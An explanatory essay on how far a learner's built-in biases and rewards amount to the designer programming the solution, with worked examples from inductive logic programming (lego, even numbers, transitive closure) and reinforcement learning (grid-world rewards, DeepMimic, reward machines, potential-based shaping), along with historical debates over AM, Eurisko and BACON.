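# When designing a learner's biases and rewards becomes programming the solution, and what that costs

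## What a learner is given before it learns

In machine learning, a program works out a rule, or a way of acting, from examples or experience instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Before the program receives any data, a designer must choose what kinds of answer it can return and how it will compare them. A designer who tailors these choices to a single task can end up writing much of the answer. This is easiest to see in inductive logic programming, where a program learns logical rules, and reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

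### Why examples are not enough

The *hypothesis space* is the set of all solutions a learner can consider. Learning means searching that space for a solution that fits the data and, ideally, new data too. The difficulty is that many solutions usually fit the data.

Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. *Energy, Entropy, Information, and Intelligence* (2012) offers 34 instead, from the formula n⁴ − 10n³ + 35n² − 48n + 24, which gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of n. The formula can be rewritten as 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4), where the added product is zero at each of the first four places and 24 at the fifth. Multiplying that product by a different constant can make the fifth number anything. A longer list of numbers would not determine the next one either, since a longer product would be zero at every place on the list.

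*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes bowls of oatmeal by temperature, colour and smell, each with two possible values. That makes eight possible bowls, each either tasty or not. A learner finds out whether six of them are tasty and has to predict the other two. Those two can be labelled in four ways, all consistent with what the learner has seen. Whatever it predicts, both predictions are right under one labelling, one is right under two, and neither is right under the last. Averaged over the four labellings, it gets half its predictions right, the same as it would by flipping a coin.

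Tom Mitchell concluded in 1980 that a learner that relies only on agreement with its examples has no grounds for predicting a case it has not seen. It also needs a *bias*, which he defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond strict consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins's survey of the subject). This is now usually called *inductive bias*, and the term does not imply prejudice or error.

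In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer formalised this point in the "no free lunch" theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) summarises a version in which every learner averages exactly 50% accuracy on unseen cases across all yes-or-no classification problems. This average treats all target functions as equally likely, including those with no pattern.

The theorem depends heavily on the last assumption, that every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely. Under that assumption, no evidence can change the odds on the next case, and critics have replied that the theorem describes a universe in which nobody could learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that Wolpert never justified the assumption. They keep a weaker claim that doesn't need it: any learner that takes in only data does badly in some situation where another such learner does well.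 They also point out that many standard methods take in both data and a model that somebody chose. The most one can reasonably ask of these methods is that they do as well as possible relative to that model.

The restrictions placed on a learner before it sees any data can determine what it predicts. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example small enough to count the possibilities. The learner has to find a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. It sees three points: 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these points. If the learner is restricted to straight lines, of which there are 361, only one fits. That function returns its input unchanged, so it predicts that 0 goes to 0. But the learner could equally be restricted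 to cubics that begin x³ − 4x², with only the last two coefficients left open. There are also 361 of these, and again only one fits, but it predicts that 0 goes to 9.

Picking one function out of all 19¹⁹ takes about 81 bits of information. Restricting the learner to a class of 361 supplies roughly 72 of those bits, which leaves eight or nine for the examples. The figures are the same for the lines and the cubics, so these counts can't be used to distinguish a sensible general preference from a rigged one. Ebtekar and colleagues built the cubic class by copying the leading terms of the particular cubic they wanted it to contain, which makes it a *task-specific bias*, one chosen for a single task. A preference for straight lines is useful on many problems, so it is closer to a *domain bias*. In the extreme case, the class has only one member and the designer has supplied the whole answer.

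A learner cannot get all of its biases from data. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to choosing biases, because a record of past problems is still data, and without some prior preference it gives no reason to expect one possible next problem over another.

### Learning rules from examples

Inductive logic programming, or ILP, expresses both its data and its answers in logic. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, introduce it with a toy task about four people and whether they are happy. The system starts with some *background knowledge*, meaning facts and rules that it receives before it learns:

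```
lego_builder(alice).     enjoys_lego(alice).
lego_builder(bob).
estate_agent(claire).    enjoys_lego(claire).
estate_agent(dave).
```

The word before the brackets is a *predicate*, a property or relation, and the name inside is whatever has the property. So the first fact means that Alice is a lego builder. Anything absent from the list counts as false, which is how the system knows that Bob does not enjoy lego. Then come the examples. There is one positive example, `happy(alice)`, and there are three negative ones: Bob, Claire and Dave are not happy. From this the system should arrive at a rule:

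```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

The capital letter is a variable that stands for anyone, the sign `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and". The rule means that a person is happy if they are a lego builder and enjoy lego. A rule succeeds when, together with the background knowledge, it implies every positive example and none of the negative ones. Cropper and Dumančić list six candidate rules, and only one succeeds.

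| A person is happy if that person... | Whom the rule makes happy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| is a lego builder | Alice, Bob | wrong about Bob |
| is an estate agent | Claire, Dave | misses Alice |
| enjoys lego | Alice, Claire | wrong about Claire |
| is a lego builder and an estate agent | nobody | misses Alice |
| is a lego builder and enjoys lego | Alice | fits |
| is an estate agent and enjoys lego | Claire | misses Alice |

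These six candidates are all the rules that can be built from one or two of the three predicates with a single variable. A restriction on the form of the rules a learner may build is a *language bias*, and the result here depends on it. If the designer loosened it so that rules could mention people by name, `happy(alice)` would fit the examples just as well as the learned rule. But it would imply nothing about anyone else, whereas the learned rule implies that a newcomer who builds lego and enjoys it is happy. The four examples give no reason to prefer either rule. If the designer instead tightened the bias by leaving out `enjoys_lego`, three candidates would remain, and all of them would fail.

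Real tasks involve relations between several things, and rules that refer to themselves, so the space of possible programs is infinite unless someone restricts it. *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (2026) gives this as the reason most ILP systems still depend on a language bias that the user sets in advance. Popper, a widely used system, is typical. According to *ALBI* (2026), the user names the predicate to learn and the predicates that may appear in its definition, specifies the direction and type of their arguments, and limits the number of variables, conditions per rule and total rules. Cropper and Dumančić describe setting such limits as a trade-off, because the search may never finish with a weak bias, while a strong one may exclude a good solution. They count this difficulty among the main obstacles to wider use of ILP.

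### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning does not use labelled examples. The learner, called an *agent*, acts in an environment. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a cycle in which, at each time step, the agent observes the current *state* and selects an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical *reward*. The agent learns a *policy*, which maps states to actions (or, more generally, to the probability of each action), much as an ILP system learns a rule.

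The agent tries to maximise the rewards it collects over time, not just the next one. The quantity in question is the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return if γ is 0.9, but less than 0.001 if γ is 0.5, which gives the agent almost no reason to work towards it.

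The *reward function* produces these numbers, and somebody has to write it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, uses a small test world to show the choices involved. An agent lives for 200 steps on a grid of sixteen squares, with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls between. It can move in four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry at any step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. On each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The designer judges success by the *task metric*, which here is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

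The obvious reward function copies the metric, giving 1 for a step without hunger and 0 for any other. This reward is *sparse*, meaning it comes only with success. An agent that starts out thirsty and moves at random must happen to find the water, drink, find the food and eat before it receives anything except zeros, and until then it cannot tell a useful step from a useless one. A *dense* reward gives information at most steps. For a version of this world, Singh, Lewis and Barto had earlier arrived at a function that deducts 0.05 for a step spent hungry and thirsty but only 0.01 for a step spent hungry and not thirsty. Drinking now reduces the penalty at once, even if the agent has never eaten. According to Booth and colleagues, rewards of this general kind let many algorithms solve the task faster. Through them, the designer also gives the agent knowledge it would otherwise have had to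 discover, that it should deal with thirst on the way to food.

### Where the designer's knowledge goes

In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write that the reward is the designer's way of communicating "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". By that principle, a chess program should earn reward for winning and none for capturing pieces, since capturing pieces is only the designer's idea of how to win. Booth and colleagues quote this principle but say practitioners seldom follow it, because sparse rewards are hard to learn from. They add in a footnote that Sutton and Barto depart from it themselves, in an agent whose reward includes a bonus for exploration.

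A designer can put knowledge of the task into both the language bias and the reward function, from a loose hint to the finished answer. In ILP, a designer might only list the predicates a rule may use. They might also add mode declarations, which state how those predicates' arguments may be used; rule templates, which fix such things as the number of extra variables; or metarules, which leave only the predicate names blank. In reinforcement learning, a designer might reward success alone, or add terms that guide the agent towards it (*reward shaping*) until nearly every step has its own reward or penalty. The question is at what point along this range the designer has programmed the solution, and what the drawbacks are.

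Language biases and reward functions differ in one respect. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) separates restriction biases, which put hard limits on the hypothesis space, from soft biases, which keep the space wide but favor some hypotheses over others. A language bias is a restriction bias, so if no permitted rule expresses the right answer, more examples will not help. A reward function ranks policies without excluding any, but a poor ranking can steer the agent away from a good policy that it could represent.

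As for the costs, there are three, and it is easy to run them together.

One drawback is the *expert labour* required. Someone who understands the task has to choose the predicates, set the limits and adjust the numbers in the reward. Cropper and Dumančić say hand-made background knowledge is often difficult and expensive to obtain. This work is needed even when the result is flawless. A tool that wrote the bias or the reward automatically could remove the work without fixing any other fault in the design.

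*Lost solutions* are good answers that the learner cannot reach because of how someone set it up. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) recognised early that if a designer fixes a language that does not suit the task, the learner may be unable to describe the concept, and therefore unable to learn it. This problem is unusually easy to see in the lego example without `enjoys_lego`, because every remaining rule fails on the examples. Often some permitted rule fits tolerably well, and the output does not show that a better one was excluded. The loss also depends on the designer's judgement, since even a tight restriction loses nothing if it includes the best available answer.

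*Brittleness* is a sharp loss of performance when the conditions a design assumes no longer hold. A design can take little effort to produce and exclude nothing that matters today, yet still be brittle. In the grid world, the walls might move, or the food might start to satisfy thirst as well, so that a reward for drinking sends the agent on a pointless detour. Changes outside the task can matter too. Booth and colleagues ask whether a reward function that an expert has tuned with one learning algorithm or discount factor still works with another.

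## The case that a narrow language bias is most of the program

Some of the sharpest criticism of hand-set language bias comes from people who build ILP systems. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) report a common complaint that a human has to fit the language bias to the task by hand before the system has any chance of finding the program. By then the designer has done much of the difficult work, and "all the program synthesis system needs to do is fill in the blanks". Their own system, ∂ILP, learns rules by gradient descent, the gradual numerical adjustment used to train neural networks, and still works reasonably well when a fifth of its examples are mislabelled. But it also needs a template, and they call this need "the key weakness in existing ILP systems, ours included".

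They add that the strength of the complaint depends on how much information the template contains. For small tasks, one can check how much it contains.

### Three templates for one program

Evans and Grefenstette compare three kinds of language bias on the task of learning which whole numbers are even. The background knowledge states that 0 is zero and lists which number follows which: `succ(0,1)`, `succ(1,2)` and so on. A correct program is:

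```
even(X) :- zero(X).
even(X) :- even(Y), pred(Y,X).
pred(X,Y) :- succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y).
```

Zero is even, and so is any number two above an even number. The helper `pred`, whose name is arbitrary, links each number to the one two above it. This program is harder to find than the lego rule because the definition of `even` is *recursive* (it refers to itself) and because the system isn't given `pred` and has to invent it. ILP researchers call this *predicate invention*.

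Mode declarations for the task look like this:

```
modeh(even(+nat)).
modeh(pred(+nat,+nat)).
modeb(zero(+nat)).
modeb(even(-nat)).
modeb(pred(-nat,+nat)).
modeb(succ(+nat,-nat)).
modeb(succ(-nat,+nat)).
```

A `modeh` line permits a predicate on the left of the "if" sign, and a `modeb` line permits one on the right. A plus marks an argument whose variable must already appear in the rule, a minus marks a place for a new variable, and `nat` means a natural number. Evans and Grefenstette single out `modeb(pred(-nat,+nat))` as particularly restrictive. This line names the helper and puts the new variable in its first argument, as in the finished program. Cropper and Dumančić, who describe mode declarations as the most popular form of language bias, note that a declaration can also limit how often a rule uses a predicate. A designer might allow `parent` twice because nobody has more than two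 parents.

Metarules give away different information. These are the ones that Metagol, another ILP system, needs for the same task, in a slightly simplified notation:

```
P(A) :- Q(A).
P(A) :- Q(B,A), P(B).
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), Q(C,B).
```

P and Q are blanks for predicate names, and each rule has its own. To produce the correct program, the learner has to write `even` and `zero` into the top line, `even` and `pred` into the middle one, and `pred` and `succ` into the last. The designer has already written everything else, including the recursion and the helper's repeated use of one relation.

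The rule templates in ∂ILP are looser. Each template fixes the number of extra variables, which appear only on the right of the rule, and whether the conditions can use predicates that the system is still learning. For `even`, the designer asks for one rule with no extra variables and only supplied predicates, and another with one extra variable and learned predicates allowed. For `pred`, the designer asks for a rule with one extra variable and only supplied predicates.

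| | Predicate names | Positions of variables | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode declarations | A list of those allowed | Partly fixed, by the plus and minus signs | Allowed, with some limits on its form |
| Metarules | Left blank | Fixed exactly | Fixed exactly |
| Rule templates | Only "supplied" or "learned" | Only the number of extra variables | Allowed, with its form left open |

Evans and Grefenstette use this comparison to argue that the complaint applies less to their system than to the others. That seems right, though the template for `even` still contains a large hint, because it specifies that the program needs exactly one helper and that the helper relates two things. When finding the helper is the hard part of a task, a designer who knows this has probably already seen the solution.

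### Counting what is left to learn

A smaller task of theirs is simple enough to count. Four points stand in a row, and the background knowledge contains the links between neighbours: `p(a,b)`, `p(b,c)` and `p(c,d)`. The system has to learn `q`, which holds whenever one can get from one point to another by following links forwards. Six of the sixteen possible pairs are positive examples and the other ten are negative. Mathematicians call `q` the *transitive closure* of `p`, and a correct definition is:

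```
q(X,Y) :- p(X,Y).
q(X,Y) :- p(X,Z), q(Z,Y).
```

The designer provides two rule templates. One allows no extra variables and only the supplied predicate `p`. The other allows one extra variable and requires `q` among the conditions. Every rule must have exactly two conditions, so ∂ILP writes the opening rule with `p(X,Y)` twice, which doesn't change its meaning. ∂ILP discards duplicates, circular rules (those that repeat the head as a condition) and rules whose conditions omit X or Y. This leaves 8 rules for one template and 58 for the other. A program takes one rule from each, so there are 8 × 58 = 464 programs, and picking one takes about 8.9 bits.

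Three of the 464 are correct, so a random guess would succeed about once in 155 tries. All three start with "q if p" and differ only in whether the recursive rule chains a link to a path, a path to a link, or a path to a path.

Now suppose the designer uses metarules instead:

```
P(A,B) :- Q(A,B).
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), P(C,B).
```

If the designer also fixes P as `q` and requires the program to use each metarule once, the only remaining choice is whether to write `p` or `q` in each of the two blanks. That makes four programs, or 2 bits.

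| Blank in the non-recursive rule | Blank in the recursive rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| p | p | correct |
| p | q | correct |
| q | p | derives nothing |
| q | q | derives nothing |

A blind guess succeeds half the time. Even this overstates how much the learner has to do, because the two programs that fail both contain the circular rule "q if q", which ∂ILP would have excluded before counting. Under the same policy, the metarules leave two programs, both correct, so the learner doesn't need the sixteen examples to choose a correct one.

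The figure of 464 also overstates how much the learner has to decide. Six of the eight non-recursive rules can never apply to this row of points, because they require a point that links to itself or a link that runs both ways. The only real choice of non-recursive rule is between following `p` forwards and following it backwards.

These counts have limits, some of which favour the systems under attack. The assumptions fix the number of bits left for the learner, but the designer's share, and so whether the bias is "most of the program", also depends on the starting space. One possible starting space is every pair of two-condition rules with at most one extra variable, built from `p` and `q` and pruned in the same way. There are 84 such rules and 3,570 pairs, counting a rule paired with itself, so choosing a pair takes 11.8 bits. From there, the rule templates supply 2.9 bits, and the metarules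 supply 10.8 if circular rules are excluded. Both figures grow if the starting space also includes longer rules, and because the space of all programs is infinite, one can push the designer's share of any solution as close to 100% as one likes by starting from a larger space.

How much the learner has left to do also depends on the background knowledge. The example has a single background predicate, so the learner has very few names to choose from when filling in the metarules. With nine more two-place relations, all irrelevant, each blank would have eleven possible names. The same two metarules would then allow 121 programs, still with only two correct, and a blind guess would succeed about once in 60 tries. Metarules give the learner the shape of a program, but if the difficulty lies in choosing the right relations from a long list, the learner still has to solve that problem. A designer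 who supplies `p` and leaves out the nine irrelevant relations has solved it for the learner, in a part of the set-up that doesn't look like a template.

### What ILP researchers reply

Evans and Grefenstette themselves responded by trying to eliminate hand-made templates, using a large cluster of machines to work through possible templates automatically. Proponents of metarules reply that a good metarule is not specific to one task. Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020), in *Turning 30*, illustrate this with the *chain* metarule, `P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B)`. With list operations as background knowledge, it produces a program that drops the first two elements of a list. Cropper and Dumančić use the same metarule to define a grandparent as the parent of a parent. A bias that works for both tasks is closer to a domain bias than to a hidden solution to either task.

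This reply is good but incomplete, because somebody still has to decide which metarules to provide. Both surveys report little work on how to choose them for a given task. Researchers have started to look for universal sets that would cover whole classes of programs. Until such sets exist, a designer who picks exactly the two metarules that transitive closure needs is using knowledge of transitive closure, however general each metarule is.

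Cropper and colleagues have two further answers to the criticism that ILP relies too heavily on hand-made background knowledge. One is predicate invention. To drop three elements from a list, Metagol can apply the chain metarule twice and make up a helper:

```
f(A,B) :- tail(A,C), inv1(C,B).
inv1(A,B) :- tail(A,C), tail(C,B).
```

Here `tail` removes one element and `inv1` removes two. The other answer is to carry knowledge from one task to the next. A version of Metagol takes a set of tasks, solves those that need only one rule, adds the solutions to its background knowledge, and then attempts the harder ones with an extra rule allowed. In experiments, this did much better than learning each task separately because the system often reused what it had learned.

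Both methods reduce what the designer has to supply. Earlier systems failed at predicate invention partly because nothing determined how many arguments a new predicate should take or in what order. In Metagol, the metarules determine both, so the designer writes fewer predicates but depends more on having chosen the right metarules.

A recent robotics experiment shows how these choices accumulate outside textbook examples. Borys and Stepanova (2026), in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, used Popper to learn the rules for building towers of blocks in a simulated grid world. A single program for the whole task would have needed too loose a bias, so they split the task into three predicates: which material belongs at which height, what counts as a tower, and where a tower may stand. They fixed the order of learning and gave each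 predicate its own bias. The bias for the tower predicate, for example, allowed recursion, three list operations, the relation between one height and the next, and the material rule the system had just learned.

The system did more than fill in a blank. From towers of two and three blocks, it learned a recursive definition that also covered towers of four, and it handled blocks and building sites it had not seen. Still, Borys and Stepanova had written the rule that the fourth level takes wood into the background knowledge. They also supplied some of their knowledge through the examples. The system needed 243 examples on average to get all three predicates exactly right, but only 77 when they picked them by hand. They name the system's lack of autonomy as a primary limitation, since it relies on "manual engineering" of the predicates, the encoding of the demonstrations and the biases, and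 they say that restrictive biases need careful tuning.

### Skill that a designer can buy

A test score doesn't show any of this. On the row of four points, a learner that searched 464 programs and one that only had to choose between two correct ones would both classify all sixteen pairs correctly.

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made the general version of this argument in 2019. He argued that a system's skill at a task depends on what its developers built in, how much training data they gave it, and how well it generalises. With unlimited prior knowledge or data, developers can reach any level of skill they like, and the score doesn't show how little the system worked out for itself. Chollet designed a puzzle benchmark with this in mind, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, rejects task-specific skill as a measure of intelligence for the same reason.

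Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he counted built-in knowledge against the system. Roughly, he defined a system's priors on a task as the fraction of the shortest solution's description that the system already contains at the start. This is the designer's share, measured by description length instead of the number of candidate programs. It doesn't require listing a starting space, but no general procedure can compute the length of a shortest description, so the definition doesn't provide a general way to calculate the share.

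One can accept the point about scores without accepting the definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue in which one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but agrees that such efficiency is one sign of it. Chollet's argument is about how much credit belongs to the learner rather than the designer, and someone who only needs a correct definition of `q` has no reason to care about that.

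### AM and the question of where its power came from

Researchers were arguing about this sort of credit long before ∂ILP. In 1976 Douglas Lenat completed AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. He gave it about a hundred concepts, mostly from set theory, and some 250 *heuristics*, rules of thumb for proposing new concepts and judging which were interesting. AM used these to arrive at the natural numbers, multiplication and primes, and it conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes.

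Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as a case study in bad method. They objected that AI researchers build impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, and that AM's techniques were "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". If readers can't tell what the heuristics contain, they can't tell how much of the mathematics AM discovered and how much Lenat had built in. Lenat agreed with their general moral and admitted some sloppiness in his write-up, but he thought most of their specific objections could be answered. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, later counted AM as a success because it did interesting and novel things, but as a methodological failure because nobody ran the follow-up studies that would have explained why it did them.

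The most useful explanation came from Lenat, whose own work was being criticized. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, he and Brown describe the heuristics as AM's source of power, and say that AM reached its limits because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. They also identify a bias that Lenat had not deliberately designed. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp, and made new concepts by altering the code. For example, its test for whether two lists were equal compared their first elements and then applied the same test to the rest. Deleting the comparison of first elements leaves a test for whether two lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Small changes to Lisp code often produced meaningful mathematics because Lisp and mathematics are closely related. When Lenat tried the same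 method on heuristics, which have no such relation to Lisp, the changes nearly always produced useless results.

This criticism differs from the one about templates and is in some ways more troubling. The choice of language made the natural numbers easy for AM to reach, although nobody had written them in, and Lenat took years to notice. A count of explicit restrictions, like the one for transitive closure, would not have revealed this.

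Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was supposed to learn heuristics as well as concepts. In 1981 it won a national tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships and fight with them. The journalist George Johnson wrote that it had designed its fleet on principles it discovered itself, "with some help from its inventor". In *EURISKO*, Lenat wrote that he had reviewed the results after about every twelve hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He put the credit for the win at about 60% his and 40% the program's, and added that neither could have won alone. This is a fair reply to the whole complaint, since a program may still contribute something essential when its designer does most of the work. But the larger hopes for AM came to nothing. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) observed that no generation of automated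 super-mathematicians appeared.

### Data that someone has already understood

A designer can also narrow a task by choosing how to describe it. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter pressed this objection in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992). One of their targets was BACON, a program by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues that rediscovered scientific laws, among them Kepler's third law of planetary motion. BACON looks for a combination of quantities that stays constant. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio, and if one rises while the other falls, it tries their product. With D for a planet's average distance from the sun and P for the time it takes to go round, both relative to the Earth's, three steps are enough:

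| | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |

Distance D and period P rise together, so BACON tries D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is constant. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter pointed out that BACON was given only the two columns it needed. They doubted that Kepler would have taken thirteen years if someone had handed him the same table and told him to find an equation. They thought most of the discovery was deciding to compare distance and period, which people had done before the program started.

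In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Herbert Simon gave fourteen people the same two columns of figures without saying what the numbers stood for, and four of them found Kepler's law. Most of the group failed, which counts against the idea that the program had nothing left to do. But four people were able to finish the search in a laboratory session, which is roughly what the critics had said.

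The other main target was the Structure-Mapping Engine, which finds analogies, such as the one between the solar system and an atom, by matching the relations in two descriptions. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter complained that people had written those descriptions with the right relations already picked out, which made the match almost inevitable. In their reply, *Analogy Just Looks Like High Level Perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998), the program's developers pointed out that some of its descriptions came from other programs rather than from a person with the analogy in mind, and that its matching procedure was the same in every domain. They also made the same charge against Copycat, the analogy program from Hofstadter's group. Copycat builds its own descriptions of short strings of letters, but it does so with concepts such as "successor" and "opposite", which its designers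 had chosen by hand for a world made only of letters.

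## The case that a detailed reward is a policy in another form

Unlike a set of metarules, a reward function doesn't exclude any policies, so one can't count what it rules out. But a designer can make a reward so detailed that the agent can choose what to do just by comparing the next few rewards. The reward then contains the policy, and training mostly copies it into the agent. Few rewards are that detailed.

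### Five rewards for one kick

Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters to kick, flip and dance. In one task, a humanoid has to strike a target with a part of its body such as a foot. The target is less than a metre away, and its height and direction change between attempts. A designer could reward this in at least five ways:

| Reward | When the agent earns it | What the agent still has to find |
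|---|---|---|
| Success only | The foot comes within 20 cm of the target | Everything about kicking |
| Distance to goal | More as the foot gets nearer | How to balance, and how to swing the leg |
| Subgoals | On shifting its weight, lifting the knee, turning the hips | The movements that link these stages |
| Tracking a motion | At every moment, for resembling a recorded kick | The commands that produce those poses |
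| Matching a controller | Whenever it issues the command that an existing program would issue | Nothing except how to copy |

Peng and colleagues used a distance reward for the task itself. Until the foot hits the target, the agent earns e^(−4d²), where d is the foot's distance from the target in metres. The reward is 0.02 at one metre, 0.37 at half a metre and 0.85 at 20 cm. The designer has added the assumption that nearer is better, which is mostly true, although a good kick may start by drawing the foot back.

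They combined this with a reward for tracking a reference motion, either a recording of a person or an animator's drawing. The reward compares the character with the reference at each step and adds up four scores. Joint angles count for 65% of the total, the positions of the hands and feet for 15%, and joint speeds and the centre of mass for 10% each. The scores drop quickly as errors grow. One foot 10 cm out of place reduces the hands-and-feet score from 1 to 0.67, and one joint 29 degrees out reduces the joint-angle score from 1 to 0.61.

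A recording contains only poses. Rewarding an agent for matching them looks very close to giving it the answer, but the agent still has to find commands that produce them in a body with weight and momentum, without falling over. To imitate a 1.28-second spin kick, the humanoid needed 67 million samples, or about 26 days of simulated practice at 30 decisions a second. The trained characters could also recover from disturbances that weren't in the recording.

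The designer also doesn't have to understand the kick, because a recording of an actor performing it supplies the solution. Peng and colleagues note that people find it hard to explain how they perform a skill, and harder still to write it into a controller. Training episodes also began at random points along the recording. When episodes instead started from a fixed pose and ran for a fixed length, the agent often failed to learn the difficult motions, even with the tracking reward.

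For the last row of the table, suppose an engineer has already written a controller that kicks well. The agent loses 1 point whenever its command differs from the controller's and otherwise gets 0, so it earns the most by copying the controller in every situation. The reward is no longer defined in terms of the target, and if the controller kicked badly, a perfectly trained agent would too.

### Rewards written openly as programs

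Designers usually write a reward as code and then hide the code from the agent, which sees only the resulting numbers. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, argue that since somebody has to program the reward anyway, the agent might as well see how it works. Their *reward machine* is a small program with a few internal states. Events in the environment move it from one state to another, and each move can pay a reward. One of their examples is a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations:

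| Machine's state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

The reward is sparse, but the reward machine also specifies the errand's two stages and their order. The agent can use this structure to learn each stage separately or to generate shaping rewards automatically. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes each state of such a machine as encoding the agent's progress toward the goal.

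Reward machines can include sequences, loops and conditions, so a designer can write quite an elaborate plan in one. But the reward machine for the coffee task contains no directions, so the robot still has to find its way to the coffee and then to the office, around the decorations. In this respect, the reward machine is a bit like a metarule.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

To say exactly when a reward contains the solution, it helps to use a form of shaping with known mathematical properties. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start with a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

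F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Roughly, the agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back. Ng and colleagues proved that this *potential-based shaping* leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

The proof depends on a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, shaping adds this to the return:

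[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each intermediate term, such as γΦ(s₁) or γ²Φ(s₂), appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to potential energy in physics, where the change in energy between two points doesn't depend on the path taken.

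In tasks that end, the leftover term doesn't shrink away, so the designer also has to set the potential to 0 in every state that ends an episode, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Otherwise the agent can collect potential on its last step, and no later step will subtract it.

### A corridor with the answer in it

In a simple example, an agent steps left or right along a corridor of five states, numbered 0 to 4. A step left from state 0 leaves it where it is. It gets a reward of 1 on reaching state 4, where the episode ends, and no other reward. The discount factor is 0.9. The *optimal value* of a state, V*, is the best return available from there. It is 1 in state 3, 0.9 in state 2, 0.81 in state 1 and 0.729 in state 0. In state 4 it is 0, because no reward is left to collect.

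Now let the designer use these optimal values as the potential. The agent's total reward for each step is then:

| State | Φ | Step right | Step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.073 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.19 |

From state 2, for example, a step right earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and a step left earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. From state 3, the reward of 1 for reaching the goal cancels the loss of potential. Every step right earns 0 and every step left earns less, so the agent has to look only one step ahead.

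Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, call the distance an agent has to look ahead the *reward horizon*. It can be as long as the whole task or as short as one step. Without shaping, an agent in state 0 has to look four steps ahead, and only one of the sixteen possible sequences of moves reaches the goal. With the optimal values as the potential, it has to look only one step ahead and compare two moves. Laud and DeJong give a learning algorithm that needs an amount of experience that grows exponentially with the reward horizon but doesn't depend on the number of states.

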